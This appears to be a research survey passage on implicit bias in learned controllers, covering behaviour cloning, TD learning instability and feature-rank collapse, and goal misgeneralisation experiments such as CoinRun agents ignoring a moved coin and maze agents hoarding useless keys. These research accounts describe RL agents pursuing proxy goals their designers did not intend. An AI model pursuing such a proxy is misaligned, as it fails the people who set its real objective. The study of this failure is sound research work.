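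GPT-6 Astra generated eight proofs that extracted machines take the same actions as the expert on valid inputs of any length, and the researchers verified them. Programs check the individual transitions, and induction extends the result to all run lengths. The machines can differ internally from the expert. For binary addition, the two methods produced machines with 22 and 17 states, while the expert has 11.

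In the strongest of these results, a controller learned to run other programs written on the grid. It was trained on 75 traces from five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. The neural controller passed tests on inputs of 500 symbols, including tests on five programs absent from training. The machine extracted from it provably runs every program for a binary Turing machine, a standard model of a general computer, on every nonempty binary input.

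For the neural controllers, exactness is proved only under assumptions about their hidden states. For the grouping method, the proof assumes that no further run would change the extracted machine. With the program-running controller, the machine stopped changing after 23 of 100 sampled runs, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

The assumption for the softmax version is that the hidden state stays close to a single intended state forever. After the extra training, the second most probable transitions had probabilities of around $10^{-7}$. If that much weight leaked from the intended state at every step and none returned, less than 1% would remain there after 50 million steps. Longer training with a stronger penalty makes the leak far smaller. Some softmax controllers had also matched trajectories of that length before the extra training, so their hidden states probably correct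 themselves in practice, but no one has yet proved that they always will.

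## How do imitation and value estimates change the bias?

Policy gradient trains a controller on the cost of its own runs. Many controllers instead learn from an expert's recorded actions or from a learned estimate of future reward. These training signals leave different aspects of a controller's behavior undetermined than policy gradient does, and different parts of the training process determine them.

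### How copying errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce an expert's action in each recorded state. The training states come from the expert's runs, but once the policy is running, its own actions determine which states come next. A small error moves the system off the expert's path, to states where the policy has less data and will probably make larger errors. A policy that outputs a continuous force doesn't round off such errors, as the controllers that learned addition do.

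Errors can grow even if the policy is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose the state $x$ is a single number, the policy outputs $u$, and the next state is $x + u$. The expert always outputs zero, so a run that starts at 1 stays there. One clone outputs $0.05x$ and another outputs $-0.05x$. On the expert's states, both have a squared error of 0.0025 per step, so their imitation loss is the same. After 100 steps, the first clone has driven the state to 131 and the second has brought it to 0.006. If the task is to stay within two units of the origin, only the second clone succeeds.

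*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version. For any $\delta > 0$, it constructs a smooth system and an expert for which some policies have a copying loss of order $H\delta^2$ over $H$ steps, but their reward falls short of the expert's by an amount that grows exponentially with $H\delta$. Other policies equally close to the expert match its reward.

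Their experiments suggest that ordinary training noise can switch a policy between these two kinds. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of data, so the weights keep fluctuating slightly. Block and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert at Walker2d, a simulated walking task. To make the problem as easy as they could, they used a deterministic simulator, a deterministic expert, and 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each. The copying loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the reward over full runs swung widely, even between consecutive gradient steps. The swings continued when every step used fresh expert runs, so a shortage of data can't explain them.

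Changes to the architecture, the network size and the regularisation didn't remove the swings. Larger batches and a rapidly shrinking step size did reduce them, but made training slower or more expensive. The most effective remedy was to keep a running average of the weights:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_t + \alpha\,\theta_{t+1}$$

A one-parameter model shows why this works. Suppose the reward collapses whenever the parameter is more than 0.1 from its best value. With a step size of 0.1 and gradient noise of standard deviation 1, the parameter is outside that range about two-thirds of the time. An average of the parameter with $\alpha = 0.001$ is almost never outside it.

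Averaging reduced the swings in every setting that Block and colleagues tried, and it never lowered performance. The swings are less serious in systems that amplify errors less. They were milder in some other tasks and harmless in a separate check on a two-dimensional quadcopter. Language models, which feed their own output back in as input, showed a similar effect. Consecutive checkpoints of a model with 270 million parameters continued the same children's story in different ways, although their losses hardly differed.

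### Training in closed loop and in open loop

Copying also changes the course of training. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) compared two identical recurrent networks on the double integrator, a standard control problem in which the network must bring a mass moving along a line to rest at the origin. Each action changes the mass's velocity, and the network observes only its position. They trained one network in closed loop, by policy gradient on 50-step runs, and the other in open loop, by copying an already trained network's responses to random inputs.

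The closed-loop network learned in three stages. In the first, it learned to push against the current position, which reduced the loss quickly but left the system unstable. If the push is $\sigma$ times the position, the matrix that advances the system by one step has eigenvalues

$$\lambda = 1 \pm \sqrt{\sigma}$$

An eigenvalue is the factor by which one pattern of motion grows or shrinks at each step, and complex eigenvalues correspond to oscillations. The system is stable only if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, and no value of $\sigma$ makes this true. With $\sigma = 0.04$, the larger eigenvalue is 1.2, and the motion grows about 9,000-fold over 50 steps. With $\sigma = -0.04$, both eigenvalues have a magnitude of about 1.02, and the oscillations grow less than threefold over the same period. Training therefore settles on a small negative $\sigma$.

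To stabilise the mass, the network must also respond to the mass's velocity. Suppose the push is $-k_1$ times the position minus $k_2$ times the velocity. When the system oscillates, its eigenvalues have squared magnitude $1 + k_1 - k_2$, so $k_2$ must exceed $k_1$ for stability. In the second stage, the loss stays nearly flat while the network learns to infer the velocity from remembered positions. This plateau ends when the largest eigenvalues of the joint system, which combines the mass with the network's memory, fall below 1 in magnitude. This change can't be seen from the network's own eigenvalues. In the third stage, the oscillations disappear and the mass reaches the origin quickly.

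Ger and Barak attribute the plateau to a conflict between short-term control and long-term stability. Reducing the loss over the first few steps moves the largest eigenvalues away from the stable region, while reducing the long-run loss moves them towards it. As their theory predicted, short training runs moved the eigenvalues outwards and long ones moved them inwards. The horizon therefore affects how the controller learns, as it did for linear controllers under policy gradient. The theory assumes a linear network with very simple recurrent connections, but the nonlinear networks went through the same stages.

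The open-loop network improved in much the same way at first. Then its loss when controlling the mass rose to a sharp peak, even though its copying loss was still falling. The control loss later fell again, while copying improved only slightly.

A policy can become a better copy of its teacher but a worse controller. Suppose the teacher has $k_1 = 0.3$ and $k_2 = 0.8$, and the student moves from $(0.04, 0)$ to $(0.2, 0.1)$. The student is closer to the teacher, but the squared magnitude of its eigenvalues has risen from 1.04 to 1.1. Its oscillations therefore grow elevenfold over 50 steps, up from less than threefold.

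Part of the peak may come from the random inputs, since behaviour cloning normally uses states from the expert's own runs. Both networks also ended up with similar policies, so in this task the kind of training affected how the policies developed more than what they became. The difference matters most if training stops early, because the peak doesn't show up in the copying loss. The open-loop peak appeared again in a harder task where networks had to follow a moving target. The closed-loop network learned the target's slow movements before its fast ones, as people do.

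### Predicting the action from its effect

Simplicity bias can help imitation if the learner predicts something simpler than the expert's choices. For example, an inverse dynamics model takes two consecutive states and predicts the action that led from one to the other. It can label videos of an expert without recorded actions, and a policy can then learn from those labels.

An inverse dynamics model infers the action from two successive states. In a maze, a move from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 4)$ means "right", and the same rule works in every cell. The expert's policy must encode a route through the whole maze, and knowing the right action at one junction helps little at the next. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, trained the same five-layer network on both tasks. The inverse model did better with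 few labelled examples, especially in complex mazes, even though it has twice as many inputs. They suggest that this is due to simplicity bias, which favours the inverse model's simpler rule.

They did not isolate this cause, and they identified another. When an expert chooses at random between equally good moves, its next action is unpredictable, but the next state reveals which move it took. In an open grid, making the expert more random worsened behaviour cloning but hardly affected the inverse model. The maze comparison also gave the inverse model the expert's true next states, as if unlimited video were available, so it did not have to solve the difficult problem of predicting where the expert goes.

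Labelling videos this way clearly beat behaviour cloning in 9 of 16 Procgen games and helped little or not at all in the others. The advantage was larger in games where the agent moves only through its own actions, which fits the argument about simplicity. But better labels don't stop errors from growing, because the final policy still learns from the expert's states.

### Bootstrapping and unseen actions

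Value-based methods train a critic, a network $Q(s, a)$ that estimates the total discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A critic could learn from the total rewards of complete runs, known as Monte Carlo returns, which would be ordinary regression. Most methods use temporal-difference (TD) learning instead, with the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action there. This use of the critic's own estimate is called bootstrapping. Each update treats the target as fixed, although changing the critic also changes the target. TD learning is therefore not gradient descent on a fixed loss, and the results on implicit bias in regression don't carry over directly.

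In offline reinforcement learning, the critic learns from a fixed dataset. Q-learning chooses the action $a'$ with the highest estimated value, but the dataset may contain no example of that action in that state. Its estimated value then comes entirely from generalisation. An online agent would try an overrated action and correct its estimate from the result, but an offline agent can't.

Suppose the critic has a single weight $w$. It gives the value $w$ to a recorded state and action, and $2w$ to the unrecorded pair that follows. The reward is zero and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the correct weight is zero. If $w$ starts at 1, the target is 1.8. Training raises $w$ towards the target, which raises the target further, so $w$ grows without limit. If the data also included an example of the second pair, in which the run ends with no reward, that example would lower $w$ five times as strongly as the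 first raises it, and $w$ would shrink to zero.

Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, generalise this to critics trained with Adam. They consider the matrix

$$S = \gamma K(X', X) - K(X, X)$$

where $X$ is the set of recorded pairs, $X'$ is the set of pairs that appear in the targets, and $K$ measures how strongly an update on one set changes the values of another. In the example, $S$ is $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$. If every eigenvalue of $S$ has a negative real part and the steps are small enough, the errors die out. Supervised learning lacks the first term, so it has no such feedback. The result is a local one, for late training in which the network's features and Adam's scaling barely change. In the two runs that they show, a walking task met the condition and converged, while the critic's loss exploded in a task with a robotic hand once it crossed the boundary.

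Bootstrapping can also affect which of several solutions a critic learns. In *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a critic with two weights learns from two transitions, each with a reward of $-0.1$. Two weight settings satisfy the TD equation exactly, but each gives the highest value to a different action. In one setting, that value is 0.22, which is impossible when every reward is negative. The equation still holds because the critic's estimate for the next state is also too high. In the other setting, the highest value is $-0.22$.

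A method that also differentiates the target can settle at the impossible solution, but TD updates move away from it. They reach the other solution from some starting weights, but more optimistic starting weights make the values grow without limit. Yin and colleagues saw a similar escape in neural networks, though their theorem covers only two weights.

### Loss of feature rank

A critic's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer, which the final layer combines into a value. The effective rank of these features is the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of the total. If the singular values are 90, 9, 0.6 and 0.4, the effective rank is 2.

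Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues found that this rank falls sharply during TD learning (*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). In offline training on Atari games, critics with 512 features often ended with an effective rank between 20 and 100. The rank fell further with more gradient steps, and performance generally fell with it. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the drop, and in a simple gridworld, neither did reinitializing the network before each round of fitting. The rank did not collapse when the networks were trained on Monte Carlo returns.

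They trace the effect to repeated fitting. When training stops early, it recovers strong patterns in the targets almost fully and weak ones only partly. Suppose it recovers 99% of one pattern and 80% of another, each state leads only to itself, and both patterns have a reward of 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct value is 10 for both. Regression on the correct values would give 9.9 and 8. Bootstrapping repeats the shrinkage in every round and ends at 9.1 and 2.9. The tendency towards low rank, which helps in matrix completion, can therefore erase distinctions that a critic needs.

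They also tried a penalty that keeps the singular values closer together. Offline, it improved DQN, the standard deep Q-learning method, on all 16 Atari games tested, by a median of 74.5%. When the agent could collect new data, the penalty improved one method by a median of 20.6% but made DQN 11.5% worse.

### Why successive features align

In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) proposed a more specific cause, bootstrapping from actions that the data may not contain for the next state. They measured the dot product between the features of each state-action pair and those of the next pair. The dot product stayed low when the critic learned from Monte Carlo returns or bootstrapped from the action recorded in the next state. It kept rising when the next action $a'$ was a fresh sample from the policy that had produced the data. Such an action is typical of the data as a whole, but it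 may not appear in that particular state. Bootstrapping alone was therefore not enough to cause the rise, and unusual actions were not necessary.

Their explanation extends a theory of supervised learning in which noise moves the weights among solutions that fit equally well, until they reach a stationary point of a hidden penalty. For TD learning with one simple kind of noise, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{TD}} = \sum_i \left\| \nabla Q(s_i, a_i) \right\|^2 - \gamma\, \nabla Q(s_i, a_i) \cdot \nabla Q(s_i', a_i')$$

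The gradients are with respect to the weights. For the last layer, these gradients are the features themselves, so the second term rewards large dot products between successive features.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on whether the next pair is in the dataset. Suppose a recorded pair has a single feature equal to 1, and the next pair's feature is $z$. If the next pair is unrecorded, the penalty is $1 - 0.9z$, which keeps falling as $z$ grows. If the data also contain a transition from the second pair back to the first, the penalty is $1 + z^2 - 1.8z$, which is smallest at $z = 0.9$, so $z$ stops growing there.

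This growth can cause the runaway feedback described above. Kumar and colleagues prove that TD learning with fixed features fails to converge if the total of the dot products is at least $1/\gamma$ times the total squared length of the recorded features. In the one-weight example, the dot products total 2 and the squared lengths total 1. Kumar and colleagues also started training from a critic that already performed well. Its performance fell immediately and the dot products rose. The training loss stayed small, so failure to fit the data doesn't explain the decline.

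DR3 adds the dot products to the training loss as an explicit penalty. The table shows its effect on two offline methods, CQL and REM. The scores are averages over an entire long training run on 17 Atari games, so stable training also raises them.

| Training data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of the full dataset | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
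| First 10%, from weaker play | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The gains were larger in some maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. In one medium-sized maze, the score after three million steps rose from 16 to 71. DR3 also prevented the loss of rank, although it does not explicitly favour high rank. This supports feature alignment as a cause, but performance with DR3 still declined from its peak in some runs. The derivation depends on an assumed form of noise, because nobody knows the real one.

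### Does low rank cause failure?

Later tests support the feedback account better than the idea that low rank itself makes a critic fail. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found the link between rank and performance when they varied only the learning rate of one method, but it disappeared and almost reversed across a wider range of models and settings. Some changes, such as a different activation function, raised the rank without improving performance. The researchers also concluded that bootstrapping alone can't explain the collapse in rank, which fits the DR3 result for recorded actions. Rank could still indicate the stage of training when other factors were held constant. It fell while the critic learned simple behaviour, and some critics later lost so much capacity that their performance collapsed.

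*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two symptoms in 612 runs of agents that collected their own data. The agents used large critics without normalisation, which makes divergence common. In one running task, critics with more than three-quarters of their units inactive kept learning, and none diverged. The collapse probably still hurt performance, since periodic resets improved it in all six paired comparisons.

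Fast growth in the estimated values was a much better warning. In two other tasks, Walker2d and Ant, some runs diverged and others did not, although only the random seed differed. Bu and colleagues ranked the runs by how fast the values grew early in training to predict which would diverge sooner. The ranking scored 0.78 in Walker2d and 0.98 in Ant, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of inactive units predicted divergence no better than chance. A fall in rank after learning had begun predicted it about as well as value growth did, so the two symptoms are not fully independent. With an added normalisation layer, none of the 32 Walker2d runs diverged, compared with 17 without it, but the layer lowered the median reward.

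TD learning can also build useful features, so feature loss is a risk but not inevitable. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) proves that an informative TD update strengthens features related to the correct values in a two-layer ReLU network. In a specially constructed problem, even imperfect estimates then provide useful targets for earlier states.

### Ties between equally good actions

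Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, using value estimates from a separate critic. In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) study the case where several actions are equally good. Their actor keeps a score for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Every score starts at zero, and each update adds the critic's value estimate for that action, multiplied by a step size.

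Two actions with equal estimates receive equal increases, so their relative probabilities don't change. But early differences can persist. Suppose two actions are equally good under the best policy, but the first looks better by 0.5 for the first four updates because the actor still plays badly after the second. With a step size of 1, their scores end up 2 apart, and the actor picks the first over the second 88% of the time.

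Hu and colleagues prove that such differences stay limited. Let $\bar\pi$ be the optimal policy that divides its choices equally among the best actions, which makes it the optimal policy with the highest entropy, or randomness. With high probability, every policy $\pi_i$ during training satisfies

$$\text{KL}(\bar\pi, \pi_i) \le \ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of actions. The KL divergence measures how far apart two policies are, and it is infinite if $\pi_i$ never takes an action that $\bar\pi$ takes. The actor therefore never completely abandons an optimal action, even without an explicit bonus for randomness or any forced exploration. The theorem assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the state's features, and it allows a single continuous run with no resets.

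A policy that keeps using several equally good routes also visits more states, so it trains on situations that a policy using fewer routes would miss. But the guarantee is very loose. With one state, two equally good actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, it allows the probability of one action to fall to about $10^{-88}$, so low that in practice the actor would never take it. Hu and colleagues call the bias weak because it keeps the actor within some distance of the most random optimal policy but doesn't necessarily make it converge to that policy.

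## Which goal does a policy pursue when training fits several?

Training can leave a tie between whole goals as well as between actions. For the cleaning robot described earlier, a reward for reaching dirt and a reward for reaching windows would have produced the same behaviour in training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define goal misgeneralisation in these terms. Let $R$ be the reward the designer intended, $\pi^R$ a policy that maximises it, $E$ the training environments and $E'$ the new ones. A policy $\pi$ misgeneralises if there is another reward $R'$ such that

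$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ on } E, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ on } E'$$

Goal misgeneralisation differs from a wrongly specified reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the policy scores badly on it once the situation changes. If the designer had instead rewarded the robot for reaching the window, the reward itself would be wrong, and the robot would score highly while ignoring dirt by the door. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), both problems can affect the same system.

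Goal misgeneralisation also differs from incompetence. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, it could follow an expert bot that took the correct route. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong route, the agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the bot and collected one penalty after another. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its past rewards.

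### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left and earns its reward by reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, but they placed it randomly in the test levels. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles.

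Langosco and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralisation if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. They measured capability failures separately, on levels with the coin mostly in its usual place, by counting runs in which the agent died or got stuck. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so they also measured how often agents would hit an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one.

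Agents hit the coin by accident often enough to make the raw score misleading. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that always moved right, with or without a jump, collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent.

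When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and it fell further as they added more such levels.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten random seeds. Their agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which is stronger evidence that the coin had no influence. They then trained agents with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and these agents collected coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where none had appeared in training. Fairly mild variation was therefore enough for the agents to extrapolate the right goal.

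### Mazes, keys and shields

In their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Their continued use of location is more surprising than the original result, because going to the corner no longer earned full reward in training.

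The second maze experiment removed location as a cue. The mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position, then tested in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Calling this a failure assumes that the designer wanted the mouse to reach lines, since the training data fit the goal of reaching yellow things equally well.

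In the third task, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the run trying to reach the key icons in their inventory display.

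Running a policy for longer can expose the same problem. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step runs in a grid with apples to eat, monsters to avoid and shields that destroy monsters on contact. Monsters were nearly always present for the first 25 steps, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step runs, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step runs behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step runs.

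Researchers designed most of these tasks to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples prove goal misgeneralisation can happen but are little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Does the simplest goal win?

The usual explanation is simplicity bias. Armstrong and colleagues state that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with its data. Langosco and colleagues, more cautiously, expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use features the network is biased towards or because they provide more frequent feedback, as keys do.

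Neither group measured simplicity separately from the result. Langosco and colleagues write that moving right "appears to be easier" to learn than reaching the coin, but their evidence is that the agent learned it. If the agent had learned to seek the coin, one could equally have called that the simpler goal. A fair test would train one agent where only location predicts the reward and another where only the coin does, compare how quickly they learn, and then check whether an agent trained with both cues pursues the goal that was learned faster. None of the CoinRun experiments made this comparison.

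Independent measures of simplicity exist, but they don't settle which of two goals is simpler for a given architecture. *SimBa* (2024) scores an architecture before training by averaging the inverse of a complexity measure over networks with random starting weights. This score can't be circular, since it uses no trained network, but it rates the architecture as a whole rather than comparing goals.

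Work on image classifiers comes closer to answering this question. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied a feature's availability, meaning how readily a network can use it, independently of how well the feature predicts the label. Networks could rely on the more available feature even when it was the worse predictor. The paper derives this bias for a ReLU network with one hidden layer but not for a linear network, so architecture is part of the cause. Availability is harder to measure in natural data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation to the correct label, so the measure partly reflects the training data.

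A single agent can also learn two proxies at once. The CoinRun agents had an actor and a critic. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates of future reward were highest near the end wall and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the actor kept moving right, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. If the actor had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back.

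The actor and critic shared most of their network and learned from the same runs, so any explanation based on simplicity has to specify which function is being learned. Moving right is a very simple rule for choosing actions, but it is less useful for predicting reward. Reward depends on how close the end is, and the wall is a visible sign of that distance. This is consistent with simplicity bias, but it is an explanation after the fact.

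### Rare exceptions

Frequency offers a rival explanation. A policy can ignore the intended goal at little cost if the two goals rarely conflict in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a simple version. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the goals conflict in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly is optimal on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each of these, so

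$$V(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) \ge V_{\max} - \alpha$$

where $V$ is the average return in training. If conflicts occur in 1% of levels, the proxy policy is within 0.01 of the best possible score. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore end at either policy.

Their experiments with ordinary training agree with this. In grid mazes, they varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%. When the proxy was a corner where the cheese usually lay, agents misgeneralised until conflicts made up around 10% of the levels, and a task with keys and chests had a similar threshold. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough for agents to learn the right goal, and much longer training lowered this threshold slightly. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough.

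Frequency can explain why agents keep a proxy that training occasionally contradicts, including the corner in the enlarged maze region. It can't be the only factor, because the same network and algorithm needed about ten times as many exceptions for a corner as for a dish. The tasks differ in several ways, but one plausible reason is that networks learn some cues more readily than others. When the goals never conflict in training, frequency gives no reason to expect one over the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterise when misgeneralisation is possible and do not model inductive bias.

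### Salience and earlier training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on what determines the learned goal. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object in small random mazes. The object was red, blue or black and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which gives 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of each agent, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 108 agents, including the original 12. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor object in the maze during at least one stage.

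They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair. Nothing in training had taught the first 108 agents how to choose between two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent and assumed that the agent picks $A$ over $B$ with probability

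$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest, leaving out near-ties.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, and the cross had the most influence of any feature. The agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond favoured red objects over diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence, far less than the cross.

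Earlier training also affected which features agents pursued. Agents kept pursuing features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second goal's new feature gained less appeal than it would have otherwise, an effect similar to that of gradient starvation.

Brown and Young built a small model of this process. It describes an object by a list $\phi$ of its features and gives it the value $\phi \cdot Sw$, where $w$ holds ten numbers that change in training and the matrix $S$, the same for all agents, controls how fast each feature gains value. Training on a goal to convergence, without a distractor, changes $w$ from $w_0$ to

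$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\|S^\top \phi\|^2}\, S^\top \phi$$

which raises the goal's value to a fixed target, $1/\tau$, by the smallest possible change in $w$.

Suppose the target is 1, all features are learned equally fast, and every value starts at zero. The table shows the effect of training on a red diamond and then on a red cross.

| Stage | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
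| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The diamond keeps its value, but the cross ends with only half the value it would have had if the agent had trained on the red cross alone, because red already supplied half of the target. In the reverse order, the cross would end at 0.5 and the diamond at 0.25. If the goals shared no feature, the order would make no difference, and Brown and Young saw no strong order effects in that case.

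They compared the full model with versions that each leave something out. The table gives the average prediction error as a KL divergence, where lower is better. For the last column, they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and predicted the choices of agents with two.

| Model | Held-out agents | From one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
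| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The features of all the goals in training, weighted by salience, therefore predict much of the behaviour. The last goal alone is a clearly worse predictor. The order of the stages does affect behaviour but accounts for little of the total variation.

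Salience is a less circular explanation than simplicity, because measurements on agents trained in one stage predicted the behaviour of different agents trained in two. But Brown and Young inferred salience from the agents' choices, so it doesn't explain why crosses are more salient than diamonds. They attribute the preference for shape to the convolutional architecture, which earlier studies had linked to such a preference, but they tested only one architecture. They also trained each agent with only one random seed.

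### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues' mouse followed colour rather than shape, perhaps partly because it saw the objects at such low resolution. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that shrinking the game's images for the network made the line disappear in about half of the mazes and the gem in about a fifth. In the largest mazes, an object that remained visible covered only one to four pixels. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze with 16 by 16 pixels, so their agents could distinguish shapes far more easily.

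Visibility explains only part of this behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in simpler mazes with clear shapes. Most agents trained on a yellow line still chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem. The researchers trace this to the colour channels. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. A green line on a black background is invisible in the red channel, so an agent that relies on red goes to the gem. An agent that relies on green can see both objects and tends to choose the line.

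In support of this, an agent's choice between a red and a green line predicted much of its choice between the red line and the yellow gem ($R^2 = 0.56$). However, the researchers could not explain one result. They expected no goal misgeneralisation in agents trained on a red line against black, because these agents had only one channel to use. Yet when the agents faced a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each.

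The channel an agent came to rely on varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, which set both the starting weights and the training levels. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Simplicity may narrow the candidate goals, but when several are about equally easy to learn, which one an agent learns can depend on chance. A developer who tests one trained agent may then learn little about another trained by the same procedure.

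### Is it a goal at all?

Shah and colleagues count a policy's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the policy performs the corresponding task well in a given setting. The policy needs no desire or internal representation of the goal, but it must be able to do the intended task after brief extra training. Under this definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour, and "moving right" can be one of them. The definition therefore avoids part of the objection that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a habit of pressing right and jumping over things.

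Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test. It compares how probable a run $\tau$ is under two mixtures, one of agents that pursue various rewards and one of devices that follow fixed rules from observation to action:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and its runs are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. In a grid world, runs that headed for the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so the agent mixture described them better. For runs that wandered at random until they met a memorised path, the values were 72 and 69, so the device mixture was slightly better.

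The researchers generated those runs from simple rules rather than trained networks, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The result also depends on which rewards and devices the mixtures include. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

The case for attributing a goal to the policy is stronger in the mazes than in CoinRun. Constantly moving right describes much of the CoinRun behaviour, but no fixed sequence of moves leads to the corner in every new maze. The mouse has to find a route, and "go to the corner" predicts where it will end up even when the route is new. Brown and Young's scores are similarly useful because they predict held-out choices.

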